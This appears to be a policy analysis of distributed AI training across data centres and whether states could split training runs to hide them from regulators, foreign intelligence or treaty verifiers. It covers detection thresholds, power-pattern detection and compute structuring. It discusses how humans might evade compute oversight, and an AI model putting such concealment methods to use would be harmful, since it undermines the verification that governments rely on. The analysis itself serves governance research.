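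Google's more recent results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained models of up to 9 billion weights in eight separate groups, and these matched conventionally trained models on standard tests. In one comparison in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), the average scores were 64.1% and 64.4%. These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier estimate, since a moderate loss of effective compute may change test scores only slightly. The team also found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow. If that continues, the penalty at the largest scales could be small, but models of 9 billion weights are far too small to settle the question.

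Sites also lose time if they have to stop training to exchange updates. INTELLECT-1, a model the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, spent about 38 minutes training and 8 minutes exchanging in each round, so its chips were training about 82% of the time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of exchange per round, or 94.5%, although its model was seven times larger.

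The paper's connection speeds do not fit the 70-second figure. At the assumed maximum upload speed of 110 megabits per second per site, one compressed update of about 16 gigabits would take more than two minutes to send. The intended unit may have been megabytes, which would make the connections eight times faster than stated. The figures are therefore good evidence that compression works, but weaker evidence that ordinary home or office connections would be enough.

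### The largest runs so far

The table's compute figure for Consilience comes from the formula C = 6ND. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and it rates its GPT-4.5 estimate as low-precision.

| Model | Year | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Where it was trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 x 10^22 | Up to 14 groups of chips, over the internet |
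| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 2.9 x 10^23 | Several sites, over the internet |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72.7 billion | 4.8 x 10^23 | Up to 20 groups of chips at a time, over the internet |
| Google's test model | 2026 | 12 billion | Not given in the announcement | Four US regions, at 2 to 5 gigabits per second |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Not public | 6.4 x 10^25 | Several of the developer's data centres |
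| Grok 3 | 2025 | Not public | 4.6 x 10^26 | One site |

Covenant-72B was the largest published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026, according to Rahman. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could take part, and at least 70 participants contributed. A scoring system checked whether each update improved the model and excluded poor ones.

Covenant-72B is comparable to centrally trained models of similar size, but those models are fairly old. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models also differ in their data and training recipes. Newer and better data could explain some of Covenant-72B's success.

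Grok 3 used almost 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4, at about 5 x 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The leading models of late 2026 may have used more, but their developers rarely publish the figures. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute that triggers the EU's reporting duty and less than a two-hundredth of the threshold in US state laws.

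The largest single AI data centre has also doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In late May 2026 the largest was Meta's Prometheus, with computing power equal to about 760,000 H100 chips. At 40% of its top speed, Prometheus could match the total operations of the Covenant-72B training run in under half an hour.

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, which shows that this approach can work at a much larger scale when one company controls the sites. Google trained Gemini 1.5 the same way, according to Kryś and colleagues, though neither company has published the distances between its sites. If the data centres were close together with very fast connections, the runs would be only weak evidence about training across a continent. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-weight model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

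Some work after the main training run is easier to distribute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and a program rewards its better answers. Separate sites can generate the attempts without exchanging gradients, even if their copies of the model are a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of chips this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-weight model.

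In its December 2025 study, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteer networks are unlikely to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project to date, Folding@home, simulated proteins at a peak of 2.4 x 10^18 FLOP per second. A network that could train AI at that speed for 100 days would use about 2 x 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-4's training run.

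### Linking 23 sites with dedicated fibre

A company that can afford its own fibre can avoid the losses that come with infrequent exchange. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, next to gas power plants with spare capacity. The sites would use 10 gigawatts in total, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect them in a ring.

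In about 100 days, the network could complete a training run of 5 x 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the size of Grok 4's. The study assumes a model with 72 trillion weights and a gradient exchange at every step, so the copies don't drift apart and reduce the model's quality. Each step would take about five seconds, so the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second to avoid slowing training by more than 5%.

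Light travels through 4,800 kilometres of fibre in about 24 milliseconds, so distance would not prevent distributed training. Moving the data is harder, because it would require a connection of six million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres, excluding chips.

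The calculation leaves out some difficulties. Epoch AI chose the power plants to show that enough electricity exists, and does not expect them to be available. It also says that permits for laying fibre across several states would be complicated to obtain. The result suggests only that the cost of the network is not an obstacle for a company already spending tens of billions of dollars on the sites.

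Rahman estimates that the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP training run over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as for the same run at a single site.

### Why developers join sites

Large companies spread training across several sites mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well over 100 megawatts and cite projections of at least 5 gigawatts by 2030. Few places can supply that much to one customer. In the United States, a request to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over four and a half years, according to Epoch AI. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for a single AI company that might go bankrupt, and a sudden change in demand from a very large site could destabilise the grid. These problems are easier to manage with several smaller sites.

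Hardware failures are another reason to distribute training. If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. In conventional training, a single failure can stop the whole run. In simulations by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a system divided into eight independent groups used 88% of its capacity for useful work at this failure rate, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could continue with fewer chips after a failure.

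Distributed methods also let developers use chips that would otherwise sit idle. Google trained models on two generations of its own chips at once, though they ran at different speeds, and could add spare chips partway through a run. Chinese developers short of good chips have a similar reason to combine sites. Smaller groups such as Prime Intellect and Covenant AI pool machines because none of their contributors could afford a large cluster alone, and many of them want AI development to depend less on a few companies.

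Most developers would still prefer a single site if they could get the power. Linking sites adds points of failure and makes the software harder to write and maintain. A future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can provide, whereas a single large cluster can run any method that works across several sites. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest individual sites they can, and to link sites mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts. Microsoft has already announced plans to connect its large AI data centres in different regions for training.

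## Whether a state gains anything from distributed training

Companies mostly split training runs because they cannot get enough electricity at one site. Writers on AI governance worry about a different motive, which is hiding a run from a regulator. National security exemptions suggest an argument that states do not share this motive:

1. Distributed training helps a developer avoid an observer who looks for large sites or large cloud orders.
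2. A state's security programme owes its civilian regulator no report, so it has no such observer at home.
3. Splitting a run costs extra and tends to produce a worse model.
4. A state that split a run to escape its own rules would therefore pay for a freedom it already had.

No published work appears to set out all four steps. Scher and Thiergart (2024) come closest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres as long as nothing restricts them, and to become secret and spread across many sites only if an international agreement forbids them. Rahman, who modelled how a developer could evade rules this way, calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present.

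The argument holds for most domestic rules, but a state may still split a training run to hide it from foreign governments or for reasons other than secrecy.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with hiding

Only the very largest state projects would need to split a run for lack of electricity. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP draws about 45 megawatts, which many existing sites can supply. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a far larger American national project could use about 27 million H100 equivalents, or 35 times the computing power of the largest AI data centre in May 2026. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that would take 38 gigawatts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' energy efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year, so chips four years newer than the H100 would need about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites up to roughly 10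 gigawatts, so even this project might fit on one site if the government could wait for the power lines. A government can also speed up its own permits and build on military land.

A state is more likely to split a training run because its chips are already in different places. Governments tend to buy large machines for particular laboratories, and moving one takes months. In China, the shortage of good chips is another reason to combine whatever is available.

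Allies might pool machines for the same reason, though the gain can be small. Germany's JUPITER alone would need about 120 days for a 10^26 FLOP run. Together with Britain's much smaller Isambard-AI, it could finish in 98 days if linking them caused no slowdown. JUPITER has about 82% of the combined chips, so if the linked pair lost more than 18% of its capacity to communication and averaging, Germany would finish sooner using JUPITER alone.

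Combining data is a better reason for states to cooperate. Kryś and colleagues point out that distributed training lets countries train one model without moving their data across a border. Two allied intelligence services could each train on their own intercepts and exchange only the changes to the model's weights. Those changes can still reveal something about the intercepts, so the services would have to trust each other a good deal.

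A state that fears attack has a reason to spread its chips across many sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Destroying one of 20 equal sites would remove 5% of the capacity, and with newer asynchronous methods the other 19 could carry on training. Even if the enemy knew where all 20 were, it would have to hit 20 targets in several places, perhaps near cities.

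### Domestic rules that still apply

Some state training falls under domestic rules. Splitting a run across sites rarely helps a state avoid them, because the rules now in force are based on the number of operations, regardless of how many buildings the chips are in.

If an EU defence ministry trains a model with 2 x 10^25 FLOP and also lets the police use it, the ministry may have to notify the European Commission. Splitting the training across twenty data centres would not change the total compute. It would also do little to help a ministry that decided to break the law, since the Commission relies on notices from providers and does not search for large sites. Keeping the model strictly for defence would lawfully remove the duty to notify and cost nothing.

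An American contractor has a similar choice. A secrecy clause in the federal contract can override the duty to publish under California's SB 53, and a clause is much cheaper than a network of sites. Splitting a run could even bring it under New York's RAISE Act, which covers models developed at least partly in the state. The Act could apply to a run with one of its 20 sites in Buffalo, but not to one entirely in Virginia.

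An agency that wants to hide a programme from its own legislature has more to gain from distributed training. Congress would have to approve a conspicuous sum to build a new data centre, while a run spread over clusters the agency already owns may need no new line in the budget. Hiding a significant run would still breach the agency's duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, and splitting the run would only make the breach harder to spot.

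More sites also mean more staff who know about the run. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but much less effective against states, mainly because one government cannot easily reach insiders in another. That difficulty does not arise when an American engineer complains to an American inspector general. An agency hiding a run from its own legislature would probably do better with one cluster and a small team, if it had a large enough cluster.

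### The cost to a state that already owns the sites

Rahman's estimate that splitting a training run triples the cost of hardware applies to a developer with very small sites and ordinary internet connections. In that model, at 100 megabits per second, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 34 sites of 16 chips each and about $31 million of hardware. At one gigabit per second, the hardware costs about $13 million, about a quarter more than for a single site.

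Very small sites also produce worse models. Their limited memory restricts the size of the model, so much of the extra computation goes into training a small model for too long. Rahman estimates that a 10^26 FLOP run on sites of 16 H100s gives a model no better than a well-proportioned run of about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP at one site. A state with a few clusters of several thousand chips, joined by government fibre, would largely avoid both problems.

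Suppose a state already owns five clusters of 6,400 H100s. At a single site, these chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. With the 30% penalty that Scher and Thiergart use as an illustration, the run would take 117 days if split across the five clusters. The additional chip time is worth about $41 million at $2 per chip-hour. A new site with 32,000 H100s would cost about $1.6 billion at Rahman's prices of roughly $50,000 per chip, including servers and networking. Splitting the run would therefore be cheaper for this state than building a single site.

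The calculation assumes that the state has no better use for the five clusters during those four months. If analysts or weapons designers already use them, training would delay their work, and the delay could cost the state more than $41 million.

### When the observer is foreign

Distributed training can help a state hide a run from foreign intelligence services, which search for training sites directly instead of relying on reports. How much it helps depends on the size of the run.

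*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how data centres become harder to detect as they shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The researchers conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one open-source study, and intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

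On these figures, splitting a run across sites helps only if the run is fairly large. Ten thousand H100s can do about 3 x 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so a state that wants a smaller run can put all its chips in one inconspicuous building. For a larger run, Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide it.

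A state willing to wait could train in one building instead, where ten thousand chips would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 290 days. Rahman calculates that developers today gain nothing from runs longer than about four and a half months, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods overtakes them. If a treaty slowed progress, that limit might stretch to two years, making slow single-site runs much more attractive.

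A state could also hide one large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could technically run 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that this would be extremely difficult because large training runs need so much hands-on repair. A data center in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining.

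Splitting a training run across sites does little to disguise the training at a site that a treaty verifier already monitors. Training repeats the same cycle at every step, which creates a regular pattern in a building's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that the best concealment method found escaped detection in 13% of runs over a day of observation. The chips at each site of a distributed run still train step by step, so the pattern would probably remain. Other work with a regular cycle also triggers the detector, so an alarm would justify an inspection but not prove a violation.

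Tools for verifying AI workloads are not ready for use. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a LessWrong contributor who disclaims expertise, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The obvious way to cheat on such a treaty would be to use undeclared sites too small for satellites to recognise.

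### The dispute over chips and people

Those who think a verifier would catch a secret network rely mainly on counting chips and on people talking. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. It expects some technicians to talk and thinks it "highly unlikely" that the operation could stay secret.

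Scher and Thiergart, who work at the same institute, are less confident about finding the sites. The difference comes largely from the assumed size of each site. Sites in MIRI's network have no more than 16 H100 equivalents each, few enough to escape registration under its draft treaty. Twenty sites of 5,000 chips would need far fewer technicians, and soldiers or cleared contractors could do the work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that foreign agencies could still watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, front companies, and factories that a state could convert.

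Scher and Thiergart would therefore have verifiers track chips instead of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them using public information. They think verifiers could trace all but about a million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a verified US-China agreement called Plan A, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's chips, enough for nine training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

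Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, write that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. That is probably true, and it is reassuring if the danger comes from whoever is ahead. But a covert project that lags behind could still violate a treaty that caps every run at 10^24 FLOP, because 320 chips can exceed that cap in 90 days.

Ansari reports the more sceptical position of Mueller, who argues that AI computation is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. If Mueller is right, a state would hardly need to hide its training. The nuclear record gives some reason for more confidence in verification, although uranium leaves physical traces that training does not. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits international inspectors and national intelligence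 together with keeping the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War.

### What discovery would have to cost

A state deciding whether to split a training run across sites has to weigh the extra cost against the harm it would suffer if a rival discovered the run. Suppose splitting costs $300 million more and cuts the chance of discovery from 0.9 to 0.5, with both probabilities invented for illustration. If discovery would cost the state D, splitting reduces the expected loss by 0.4D, so it saves money overall only if D exceeds $750 million.

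In general, the cost of discovery must exceed the extra cost of splitting divided by the reduction in the chance of discovery:

| Situation | Extra cost of splitting | Chance of discovery, one site and split | Splitting pays if discovery costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $300 million | 0.9 and 0.5 | $750 million |
| The state already owns five clusters | $41 million | 0.9 and 0.5 | About $100 million |
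| Splitting hides the run poorly | $300 million | 0.9 and 0.8 | $3 billion |
| Sites of 16 H100s | About $3.6 billion | 0.9 and 0.5 | About $9 billion |

The last row uses Rahman's figure of $3.8 billion for the hardware of a 10^26 FLOP run on very small sites. One site could do the same run over the same two years with less than $200 million of chips and equipment, so nearly all of the $3.8 billion is the added cost of distributing the run.

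In peacetime, and with no treaty, discovery may do a state almost no harm, because the rival learns only that the government has a large cluster, which many governments announce anyway. The expected harm rises steeply if the rival might attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, and *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a former American official's call to consider striking Chinese data centres. If the only harm were the loss of a $1.6 billion site, the chance of a strike after discovery would have to be nearly one half before splitting the training run was worthwhile in the first example.

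The calculation uses a single number for the chance of discovering a split run, but that chance depends on how many sites there are. If a rival had an independent 3.4% chance of finding each of 20 sites, it would have a 50% chance of finding at least one. If its chance for each site were 11%, the overall chance would be 90%, and splitting would have achieved nothing. With 4,700 sites, as in Rahman's 10^26 FLOP example, the chance per site would have to be below one in 6,800 to keep the overall chance of discovery under 50%. The discoveries are not independent, since one arrested buyer might reveal every address. However, finding one site does not prove that it is part of a larger run.

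Discovery may also be worse for a state with a split run than for one with a single site. Under a treaty, one undeclared site might be a clerical failure, but 20 disguised sites look deliberate. If the consequences of discovery were 1.8 times as bad for the split run, the state would gain nothing by splitting in the first example, because 0.5 x 1.8 equals the original 0.9.

The calculation leaves out other options the state has. If it could bury one site for an extra $200 million and cut the chance of discovery to 0.6, burying would be cheapest whenever discovery cost between about $670 million and $1 billion. Above $1 billion, splitting would be cheapest again.

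The sum also leaves out the model's value. A split run may finish later and give a weaker model, which matters a great deal in a race but very little if the state only wants a tool for translating intercepts. Discovery also does much less harm in the last week of a run than in the first, because the state can copy the weights elsewhere in minutes once the run is over. Some governments might even want their rivals to find out, to deter them, in which case D would be negative and they would have no reason to hide the run.

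### Five cases

| State | Gain against domestic rules | Foreign observer it might avoid | Other reasons to split | Whether splitting makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost none, except to hide from Congress | Chinese intelligence, at little cost if found | Power for a huge national project; survival of attack | Rarely for secrecy |
| EU member | None | Rival intelligence services | Few chips at any one site; cooperation with allies | Perhaps, and openly |
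| China | None | American intelligence, at an uncertain cost | Scarce and mixed chips; survival of attack | Plausible for several reasons at once |
| State bound by a training cap | None, unless domestic law repeats the cap | Treaty verifier, at a possibly very high cost | Few | Yes for large runs, if it means to cheat |
| Small state renting abroad | None | The cloud company and its government | No single provider has enough chips | Only if the host country requires reports |

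American agencies have little reason to hide their computing at home. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) describes a secret request for chips that would let the intelligence agencies use the latest models. At $50,000 per chip, $9 billion would buy about 180,000 H100s, enough for five simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. The stated purpose, however, sounds more like running models than training them. The request became public because current and former officials talked about it, and spreading the chips over more sites would not have prevented that.

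A shortage of chips, rather than regulation, is what limits AI training by an EU member. If several members combined their machines, they would have good reason to announce it, because the project would need money from several parliaments. Their ministries would also have to agree on who held the model's weights, which is a harder political question than any the AI Act raises.

How much China would lose if a large military training run were discovered depends on how the United States reacted. If Washington tightened its chip controls in response, the loss could easily exceed $750 million, since a single 10^26 FLOP cluster costs twice that. China would also have other reasons to split a run across sites, including its chip shortage and the risk of attack, so an outside observer who found a split run could not infer that it was meant to hide the training.

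Scher and Thiergart worry about a state bound by a cap, and such a state could easily afford an extra 30%. It might not need to split its training across sites, since 320 chips are enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit and would fit in a few containers at an army base. Splitting becomes worthwhile if the state wants a model near the frontier, which takes tens of thousands of chips. At that scale, the verifier's best chance of catching it is to notice that the chips are missing.

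A small state that rents computing abroad has no obligations to its own regulator either, but the cloud company can observe its activity. No American rule in force requires the company to report a foreign ministry's training run, because the Commerce Department never finalized its 2024 proposal. If such a rule took effect, the ministry could divide the job among several providers to keep each order below the reporting threshold, a practice that Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. Renting chips for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $14 million, so a 30% penalty would add about $4 million. With the probabilities in the first example, dividing the job is worthwhile if discovery would cost the ministry more than about $10 million. The providers could detect the practice only by comparing customer records, which competing companies seldom do. However, the ministry would be putting its secret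 data on the machines of several foreign companies instead of one.
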